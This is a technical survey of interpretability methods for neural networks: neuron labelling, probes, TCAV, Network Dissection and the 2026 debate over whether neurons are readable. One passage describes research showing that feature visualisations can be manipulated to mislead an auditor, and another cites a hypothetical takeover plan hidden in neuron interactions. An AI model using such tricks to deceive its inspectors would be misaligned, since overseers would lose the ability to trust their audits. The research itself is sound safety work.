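The model of a careful reading is from 2020. InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014, and in one of its early layers several neurons seemed to respond to curved edges, each at its own angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) set out the case for this reading in *Curve Detectors*. Two related papers, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021), added to it. Between them they gathered seven kinds of evidence:

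- Feature visualisation produced images of curves at the expected angle.
- The photographs that most excited each neuron contained such curves, and the ones that excited it less strongly tended to contain less perfect curves.
- Drawn curves excited the neurons too. The researchers could vary the angle and the tightness of these curves independently of everything else in the image.
- When they rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, its activation fell and that of the neuron for the next angle rose.
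- The weights leading into each neuron made sense as a way of detecting curves. Detectors for short lines excited the neuron if the lines ran along its curve, and inhibited it if they ran across.
- Neurons in later layers used the curve detectors to build shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
- The researchers set the weights of a replacement by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got neurons that responded in much the same way.

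A neuron that responds to curves in photographs may be responding to something that usually accompanies them, such as the shading on round objects. Drawing the curves on a plain background removes that shading. The weights leading out of these neurons can show that the rest of the network uses them as curve detectors, which the drawings can't. The hand-set weights show that the explanation was complete enough to build a detector from, although that detector could in principle produce the same responses in a different way.

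Curves suit this treatment unusually well because anyone can draw one at any angle and predict how a curve detector should respond. Few concepts in a language model can be varied so systematically. Even in InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons limited what the researchers could do, as they knew at the time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes these neurons as an obstacle to analysing circuits neuron by neuron. It applies sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and finds more curve detectors, at angles that no single neuron had covered. The seven kinds of evidence were good evidence about the neurons studied, but the readable neurons did not account for everything the layer encoded.

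### Letting one model label another

At this pace, nobody could read every neuron in a language model. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons in its feed-forward layers. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to do the work in three steps.

1. GPT-4 received a few text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short label for the neuron.
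2. GPT-4 then received the label and some new excerpts, without the activations, and guessed the activation at each token. This is called simulating the neuron.
3. The researchers scored the label by how closely the guesses correlated with the real activations.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives "military related words" as an example of a label. Suppose the new excerpt is "The soldiers marched home", the simulated activations are 0, 10, 2 and 0, and the real ones are 0, 10, 6 and 0. The correlation is 0.91, and squaring it shows that the label accounts for about 84 per cent of the variation in the real activations, even though the simulated value for "marched" was much too low.

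Few labels did nearly as well. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's labels accounted for more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. Bills and colleagues found that labels written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4 was not the only problem.

The procedure is still in use. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to vision models, with Gemma4-12b as both labeller and simulator. One label describes a unit that responds mainly to green vegetation, especially the textures, veins and shapes of leaves, grass and plants. The simulator then predicts how strongly the unit responds to an image patch without seeing the patch, relying instead on a caption such as one describing a close-up of tall green grass. A careless caption can therefore lower the score of a good label.

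A score may be low because the neuron mixes concepts, the label is poor, or the simulator misapplies the label. A high score is easier to misread. Bills and colleagues tested labels on excerpts that included many with strong activations, where a labeller has the most help. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied two stricter tests to some of the labels GPT-4 was most confident in.

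They asked whether the neuron activates on all the text that fits the label and on nothing else. Suppose a neuron labeled "military words" responds to 10 out of 20 military words and to 5 other words, such as "camp" and "uniform". A third of its responses fall outside the label, and it misses half the words the label covers. Someone who looked only at its strongest responses could easily see only words like "soldier" and "tank" and think the label was accurate.

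A second test used activation patching to check whether the model uses each neuron as its label implies. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates on the first test, and their neurons had little or no causal effect on the second. This is stronger evidence against the method than the 1.7 per cent figure, because it concerns the labels that had seemed to work.

More recent labels can have the same fault. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in layer 16 of a small Gemma model whose labels got automated scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93. The neuron whose label scored 0.93 responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. *DUNE* splits such neurons into subunits (24 in this case), each with a more specific pattern. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead keeps the neuron whole and gives it several labels. It sorts the texts that strongly activate the neuron into groups and describes each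 group. This suits a neuron with two or three clear meanings, but many groups produce a long list of labels, and a long enough list will fit almost any neuron.

Another approach uses a graph instead of prose to record the token sequences that activate a neuron, and the graph can then predict the neuron's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that these graphs were accurate for neurons in early layers and gradually became less accurate in later ones. The models used an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete, which encourages each to respond to one concept, so their neurons were probably easier to describe than those in models without it. Neurons in a high-impact middle layer, such as the mathematics layers in Qwen and Llama, are likely to be harder to describe by their tokens than neurons near the input.

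### When the examples mislead

What a neuron seems to encode depends on which inputs the analyst collected. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences within one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the theme was different when the sentences came from another dataset.

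Neuron 1 in the two-neuron layer would behave this way. In a collection of present-tense sentences, its top examples are all plural, so an analyst would call it a plural neuron. An analyst using a collection of sentences about single dogs would see only past-tense top examples and call it a past-tense neuron. Each could check their label against hundreds more sentences from the same collection without finding a mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues say the illusion arises partly because common datasets each cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and they recommend testing any reading on more than one dataset. *Calibrated concept profiles* goes further and treats a reading as a measurement that holds only for a declared set of inputs and at a stated resolution.

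Synthesised images don't depend on a dataset, but they can misrepresent how a neuron responds to natural images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave an image classifier extra components that could distinguish natural images from images being synthesised. The network processed natural images as before, but the extra components made feature visualisation produce a picture the researchers had chosen. A developer could in principle use this trick to mislead an auditor. For everyday use, the more worrying result was that networks nobody had manipulated also processed synthesised images quite differently from natural ones. A synthesised image may therefore excite a neuron through computations that photographs never trigger.

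Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether such pictures help people predict what excites a neuron. They showed volunteers images that strongly excited a neuron and asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. People who had seen synthesised images were right 82 per cent of the time, well above the 50 per cent expected by chance. People who had seen ordinary photographs were right 92 per cent of the time.

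People can do well at that task by recognising a resemblance. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder one in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They covered part of a photograph with a square in one of two places and asked people which placement would change the neuron's activation more. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to dogs' heads should choose the placement that hides the head.

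| What the volunteers saw first | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 68% |
| Other kinds of example, including photographs | 66–67% |

People do better than chance without any help, presumably because they guess that the main object matters. Seeing pictures that activate the neuron improves their accuracy by at most eight percentage points, whatever kind of pictures they are. Recognising which inputs activate a neuron is evidently much easier than identifying what in an input causes the activation.

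### The dispute of October 2026

By the mid-2020s, the usual view was that neurons are the wrong thing to read. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says researchers had hoped to find a neuron for each concept, but quickly learned that nothing like that existed. Of the many examples supporting this view, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

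The best-known example, from *Zoom In*, is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* rejects the explanation that the neuron detects a feature common to cats and cars, because the synthesised images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In*, the curve detectors and the GPT-4 labels, changed his mind about this neuron. On 15 October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on the website of Goodfire, the interpretability company where he now works. According to the extracts in *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, he opened the grid of cat and car images, spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might show, and decided it was a V shape.

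Several predictions of the V-shape reading hold. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces, and says that rounded shapes push the neuron the other way. We would not expect it to respond to flames if it simply detected cats and cars. But the V-shape reading still has to explain the furry legs and whiskers in the synthesised images, unless those images were misleading in the way that Geirhos and colleagues describe. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says that a revision of the essay on 30 October made clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying that the neuron detects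 only V shapes. Testing it on plain drawn V shapes at many angles, like those the curve study used, would help show how much of the response depends on the V alone.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends what it detects during training and each extension can lead to others. He gives the example of a neuron that detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An analyst who saw only the finished neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but could see how each step led to the next by following the neuron through training. Under superposition, a neuron would instead combine concepts because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. Researchers can therefore test the two explanations against each other by following neurons through training.

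#### What the 90 per cent counts

Based on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly released language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

A pole is one of the two signs that a neuron's activation can take. In Qwen3, each feed-forward neuron multiplies two numbers together, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign can have a different meaning. Counting poles rather than neurons is reasonable, but it affects the total. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81 per cent of neurons have one main job at each pole. Those two jobs need not be related, so the share of neurons with a single job overall could be much lower.

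Many people compared the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent from 2023, but *I Can See Everything* points out that this is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times reports another estimate, for the same network as in 2023, which comes closest to allowing one.

| | Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What they counted | Neurons | Neurons, in a random sample of 500 | Neuron poles |
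| Standard | A short label accounts for over half the variation in activation | One main meaning | One main job, with small offshoots allowed |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The random choice of 500 neurons could shift the 70 per cent by only about four points either way, too little to explain the gap. The network was the same, but the standard, the tools and the people applying them changed. In 2023 a label had to predict activations numerically, while in 2026 someone had to judge, with the help of AI tools, that a neuron had one main meaning. A neuron can pass the later standard and fail the earlier one if, for instance, its one meaning takes a paragraph to describe, or offshoots of that meaning account for much of the variation in its activations. Better tools have surely helped too, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

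#### How easily people find a common theme

One extract in *I Can See Everything* describes a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to encoded web addresses. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. The result is striking because the link was hidden from him until then, and decoding could easily have turned up something else.

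Other examples depend more on the observer's interpretation. According to the essay, one of the most common kinds of neuron tracks a feeling or a social cue, such as the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive version. Descriptions this flexible probably let a determined reader find a common theme in many collections of text, even the top examples of an arbitrary direction. The 90 per cent figure would be much more informative if the same audit were also run on arbitrary directions, or on lists of examples mixed together from several neurons. If readers found one main job in 60 per cent of those as well, most of the result would reflect the readers' ability to find themes.

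IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Cammarata and Nanda disagree partly about what "clean" means, so they could agree on every fact about the V-shape neuron and still disagree about whether to call it clean. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria researchers use to say that a unit has one meaning: it responds to a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a particular concept, it has a short description, it plays a single causal role, or nobody can split it into smaller components. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The V-shape neuron does well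 on coherence and has a very short description. It might well fail on causal role, if later layers use it for cats in one place and cars in another, and a sparse autoencoder might split it in two.

#### Larger networks, superposition and completeness

Cammarata also argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. But in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected over 130,000 human responses on nine vision models and found none easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest of them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) may help reconcile these views. It reports that neurons whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models become more selective as models grow, while the others stay polysemantic. An audit of a large model could therefore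 find many very selective neurons without the whole network having become easy to interpret.

Superposition could still occur even if nearly every neuron encoded a single concept. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes between the two ideas. In the two-neuron layer, both neurons were polysemantic, but there was no superposition because the directions were at right angles. The residual stream can have superposition without polysemantic neurons. Each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which all write to a stream of 1,600 numbers. If each of those neurons had its own concept, the layer would be easier to read, but the neurons' directions in the stream would still have to overlap.

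Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that analysts may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they have the full picture. He imagines that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The label "pointed objects" would be correct but wouldn't reveal the neuron's role in the plan.

An analyst would have to trace how neurons act together to catch such a case, and some recent work makes that look more practical. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as the directions from sparse autoencoders, meaning that comparatively few of them account for a given behaviour. They used this to trace circuits directly through neurons, and their result doesn't depend on naming each neuron.

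Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that the essay separates its observations from its more speculative expectations. A technical companion paper is meant to give the details of the language-model audit, including how often the audit's descriptions predict a neuron's activation on new text. That paper had not yet appeared when Exame and IBTimes UK reported on the essay.

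## Testing a layer for concepts named in advance

An analyst can start with a list of concepts, collect labelled examples of each, and test whether the layer's activations can be used to distinguish them. The test produces a score, so the analyst has less room to see themes that aren't there than when reading neurons one at a time and naming what they find. The analyst can also test directions that combine many neurons.

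### Training a probe on every layer

To test a layer for past tense with a probe, an analyst

1. collects sentences and marks each verb as past tense or not,
2. runs the sentences through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and records the layer's activations at each verb,
3. trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations, and
4. measures the classifier's accuracy on sentences it has not seen.

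The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and predicts "past" if the sum is above a threshold. On the two-neuron layer, it would learn weights close to 0.6 for neuron 1 and 0.8 for neuron 2, and these weights also give a direction for the concept.

Training a separate probe on each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), for example, the curve has 13 points, one for the initial embeddings and one for each of the 12 transformer layers. The residual stream carries earlier results forward, so the height of the curve doesn't show which layer produced the information.

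Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, therefore measured what each layer adds. They used a 24-layer version of BERT and eight labelling tasks, from identifying parts of speech to working out which phrases refer to the same thing. For each task they trained a series of probes. The first saw only the embeddings, the next saw a weighted mix of the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the rise in score when the probe can also see that layer, and the average layer, weighted by these gains, summarises where the network resolves the task:

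$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}, \qquad \Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}^{(\ell)} - \text{Score}^{(\ell-1)}$$

Suppose the score is 80 with embeddings alone and rises to 86, 88 and 90 as the probe gets access to layers 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The gains are 6, 2 and 2, so the average layer, weighted by gain, is (1×6 + 2×2 + 3×2)/10 = 1.6.

By these averages, parts of speech come first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference. Programmers used to build language-processing systems as separate steps in roughly this order, and Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned the same sequence by itself. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly all of them.

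This order holds only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". The location of a task also depends on the measure. The largest gains usually came in layers 1 to 7, but a probe with access to every layer gave most weight to layers 9 to 20. An analyst looking for "the syntax layer" could defend either range. Tenney and colleagues think the early layers settle the easy examples, for which shallow clues are enough. They studied only BERT and called the work exploratory. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) disputes in its title that the locations carry over to similar models.

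### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may reflect its own training more than the layer's contents. If a layer only records which word it received, a probe could memorise that "walked" is past and "walk" is not, and score well even though the layer has computed nothing about tense. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

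They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A network trained on English has no reason to represent these tags. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. This is a control task, and it gives a measure called selectivity:

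$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang compared several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

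The three probes were equally accurate on real tags, but the large one did almost as well on nonsense tags. Its mistakes also suggest that it computed some of the linguistic information itself. It often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, an error the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and then combined them.

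Linear probes alone can miss a concept, because a layer may encode it in a way they can't read. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0 per cent and one with a hidden layer reached 92.3. Some of that gap may come from information in ELMo that the simplest probe couldn't read. But the probe with the hidden layer scored 93.0 per cent on the random version of the task, so its selectivity was −0.7.

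Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer beat its second on parts of speech, by 97.2 to 96.6 per cent, but the second layer had the higher selectivity, 31.4 compared with 26.0. The first layer is closer to the input words, so a probe can more easily memorise a label for each word there. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, used as a null model, reached 96.3 per cent. That is only 0.3 points below the second layer, so someone judging by accuracy alone would conclude that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

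The same null model had a selectivity of 20.6. This is a problem for the interpretation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property. High selectivity rules out memorisation by the probe, but an analyst still needs to compare against the untrained network to find out what training contributed.

Hewitt and Liang also assume that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this after a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, the same linear probe scored about 76 per cent on random tags with the untrained network but about 65 with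 ELMo's second layer, so the activations affect the control score too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly it allows someone to describe the labels. Memorising thousands of arbitrary tags takes a long description, and the analyst doesn't have to tune the probe's size first.

Researchers still use control tasks, but they now tailor them to the shortcut they suspect a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.284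 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The gap can be wider in small networks with a simple task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports at least 99.97 per cent accuracy for probes that read whether a running count is odd or even, and 50 per cent for their controls.

### Concept activation vectors

Even a selective probe does not show whether the network's output responds to the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested this in image classifiers using the direction from a linear classifier. They called the direction a concept activation vector and the method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors.

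Take a layer with two neurons in a network that recognises zebras. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, records the activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. Suppose it learns to call a photograph striped if

$$3a_1 + 4a_2 > 20$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two activations. A striped photograph with activations (4, 5) scores 32, and a random one with (1, 2) scores 11. The sum rises fastest in the direction (3, 4), which is at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. Dividing by its length, 5, gives the concept vector $v$ = (0.6, 0.8).

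The analyst then takes photographs of zebras and calculates how the network's zebra score, $h$, would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along $v$. This is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations, multiplied by the vector:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | $S$ |
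|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the score is 0.75. The gradients differ between photographs because later layers are non-linear. The score uses only the signs of the values, so photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 1, although the effect in photograph 2 is a tenth of the size.

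Even a classifier trained to separate two random sets of photographs produces a vector with a score. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each concept's vector many times, typically 500, with different random photographs, and kept the concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. At one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test removed it.

Kim and colleagues also tested the method where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, both the reliance on the picture and its TCAV score increased as the captions became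 less accurate. Fifty people who tried to judge this reliance from maps of influential pixels were right only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm for mild cases, although doctors associate it with moderate ones. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, so the concept plausibly explains the error. However, the score only predicts the effect of tiny changes to the activations, so testing whether the network depends on the concept requires larger interventions.

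### How the vector changes between layers

Each concept vector belongs to one layer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vectors for one concept in two layers have the same effect on the network. They moved the first layer's activations along its concept vector and ran them through to the second layer. They then compared the result with the second layer's activations moved along its own vector. If the vectors were equivalent, the two sets of activations would match.

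The vectors for "striped" from two layers of a 50-layer ResNet did not match. Their effects were closer than those of random vectors, but even optimising the second vector to match the first left an error. Nicolson and colleagues also proved that an exact match requires the computation between the layers to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with each step along the vector, which is unlikely in a trained network. The researchers speculate that the two vectors capture different components of the concept.

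The scores can also differ between layers, even when probes detect the concept at every layer. In the ResNet, the classifiers for "striped" were over 96 per cent accurate at every layer tested. The TCAV scores at a late layer implied that stripes made the network more likely to answer "tiger" or "leopard", but those at earlier layers implied no such effect. In another network, trained on synthetic shapes, the scores at neighbouring stages differed on whether a cross counted for or against the class "solid red squares".

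To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues scored how consistently the effect fell on the same side of the random baseline across layers. The score is 0 if the layers are split evenly between the two sides, 0.5 if one layer in four differs from the rest, and 1 if all are on the same side.

| | Synthetic shapes | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
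| Share of cases at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |
| Share of cases at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

Most concepts therefore have a fairly stable direction of effect, but an analyst who tests only the highest-impact layer could easily encounter an exception. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors for several layers.

Correlated concepts cause errors that checking more layers won't reveal. In one synthetic dataset, only triangles could be red. A network trained on it had a high TCAV score for red on the class "striped triangles", although colour was irrelevant to that class. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The vector for red pointed partly in the direction for triangles.

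### Matching neurons to regions of images

Researchers can also use the list to label single neurons. A typical neuron in an image classifier applies the same weights at every position, so its activations form a coarse map of the image. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared these maps with photographs in which people had marked the regions containing each of more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes.

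They kept only a neuron's strongest activations, the top 0.5 per cent over all positions and images, and measured the overlap between that region, $M$, and the region people had marked for a concept, $L$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a neuron highlights 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 2,000, and 300 pixels are in both, the score is 300/2,700, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept was above 0.04, and labeled it with the highest-scoring concept.

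*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* criticises this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. Two regions of equal size pass if they share only about 8 per cent of each region's pixels. The threshold is low partly because so few activations are kept. If a concept covers 10 per cent of the image area, a neuron that highlights 0.5 per cent can't score above 0.05, even if everything it highlights lies inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks rank. That supports comparisons between networks, but gives little reason to trust the label on any one neuron.

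Raters also judged the labels for a network trained to recognise scenes. Among the neurons that people could interpret, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth. They accepted 82 and 91 per cent of the labels written by people. The automatic labels presumably did worst in the first layer because the list of concepts had few names for that layer's simple patterns.

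Their most informative test compared neurons with arbitrary directions. They rotated the fifth layer's activations at random, which preserves all the information but makes each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. It would have stayed about the same if people's concepts were equally detectable along any direction, so training had aligned some concepts with individual neurons, at least in this network. The same comparison would also help settle the 2026 dispute about readable neurons.

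### Larger lists and statistical tests

In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) drew their labels from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They studied a layer of 64 neurons near the output of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, they collected the photographs that activated it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20 per cent. They then used a logical reasoning program to search the hierarchy for a class that fits the first group and excludes the second, a method they call concept induction.

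The program scores each label by its coverage, the share of photographs it places in the correct group. If a label fits 45 of 50 strongly activating photographs and doesn't fit 45 of 50 weakly activating ones, its coverage is (45 + 45)/100 = 0.9. Coverage was above 0.96 for all 50 neurons that responded to anything. But with so many candidate labels and so few photographs, some label may fit by accident.

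Dalal and colleagues therefore searched the web for new photographs of each label and checked whether these activated the neuron more than photographs of other things did. They compared the ranks of the two sets of activations with a Mann–Whitney test and counted 20 labels as confirmed.

| Label | Coverage | New photographs of the label that strongly activate the neuron | Other photographs that do |
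|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| Building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Paper towels and jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Coverage doesn't help tell these three apart. "Paper towels and jar" has the highest coverage, but none of the new photographs activated the neuron. The building neuron responds to buildings but also to most other things, so its activation is weak evidence that a building is present. Dalal and colleagues address this by attaching an error margin to each label, which estimates how likely an activation is to indicate the concept.

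Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, separate the two properties from the start. Saliency is the mutual information between a neuron's activations and a concept, scaled from 0 to 1, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Selectivity, which here has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's, is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency:

$$\text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{\text{saliency}_{ij}}{\sum_{c} \text{saliency}_{ic}}$$

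They tested whether both values exceeded chance by shuffling the concept labels many times and recalculating, and they corrected for the number of comparisons. The network was TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, in this case emergency-department records. The concepts were diagnostic codes, such as circulatory disease and heart failure, at three levels of detail.

Under 1 per cent of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for any code. The best examples came from early, middle and late layers, so the search gave no reason to favour one part of the network. Probes restricted to a few neurons missed the most selective neuron-concept pairs, so Knauer and colleagues argue for checking every neuron against every concept.

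A neuron's selectivity depends on which codes are on the list. If a neuron has saliency 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of two other codes, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the analyst adds ten codes with saliency 0.05 each, the selectivity falls to 0.3/1.0 = 0.3, although the neuron has not changed.

### Recursive Feature Machines

A linear probe will miss a concept whose examples lie at both ends of a direction, with the counterexamples in the middle, but Recursive Feature Machines can find it. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) used them to extract concept vectors from every layer of a language model, with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

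For each layer, the method starts with the activations at the last token of each prompt and alternates between two steps. It first fits a non-linear predictor that judges a new prompt by its distance from the labelled ones. Then it calculates which directions affect the predictor's output most, and stretches the distances along them for the next round. The second step uses a matrix called the average gradient outer product:

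$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i) \, \nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

Here $f$ is the predictor and $x_i$ are the activations for prompt $i$. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction along which the output is most sensitive overall. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) for one prompt and (−3, −4) for another, because the predictor's output rises towards both ends of a direction. The average gradient is (0, 0), so averaging misses that direction. But both prompts contribute the same matrix to $M$, with rows (9, 12) and (12, 16), and its top eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8). $M$ doesn't determine which end of the direction means more of the concept, so *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses a correlation to choose the sign.

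To detect a concept, Beaglehole and colleagues measured the activations along the vectors from all layers and trained a final predictor on these measurements. They tested the method on seven benchmarks for false, toxic or harmful text. The figures below are accuracies in detecting hallucinations, meaning invented statements, from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | HaluEval | FAVA |
|---|---|---|
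| Recursive Feature Machines, all layers | 93.8% | 68.4% |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9% | 66.1% |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5% | 61.4% |
| Recursive Feature Machine, best single layer | 91.6% | 63.9% |
| Asking Llama directly | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 65.2% | 66.9% |

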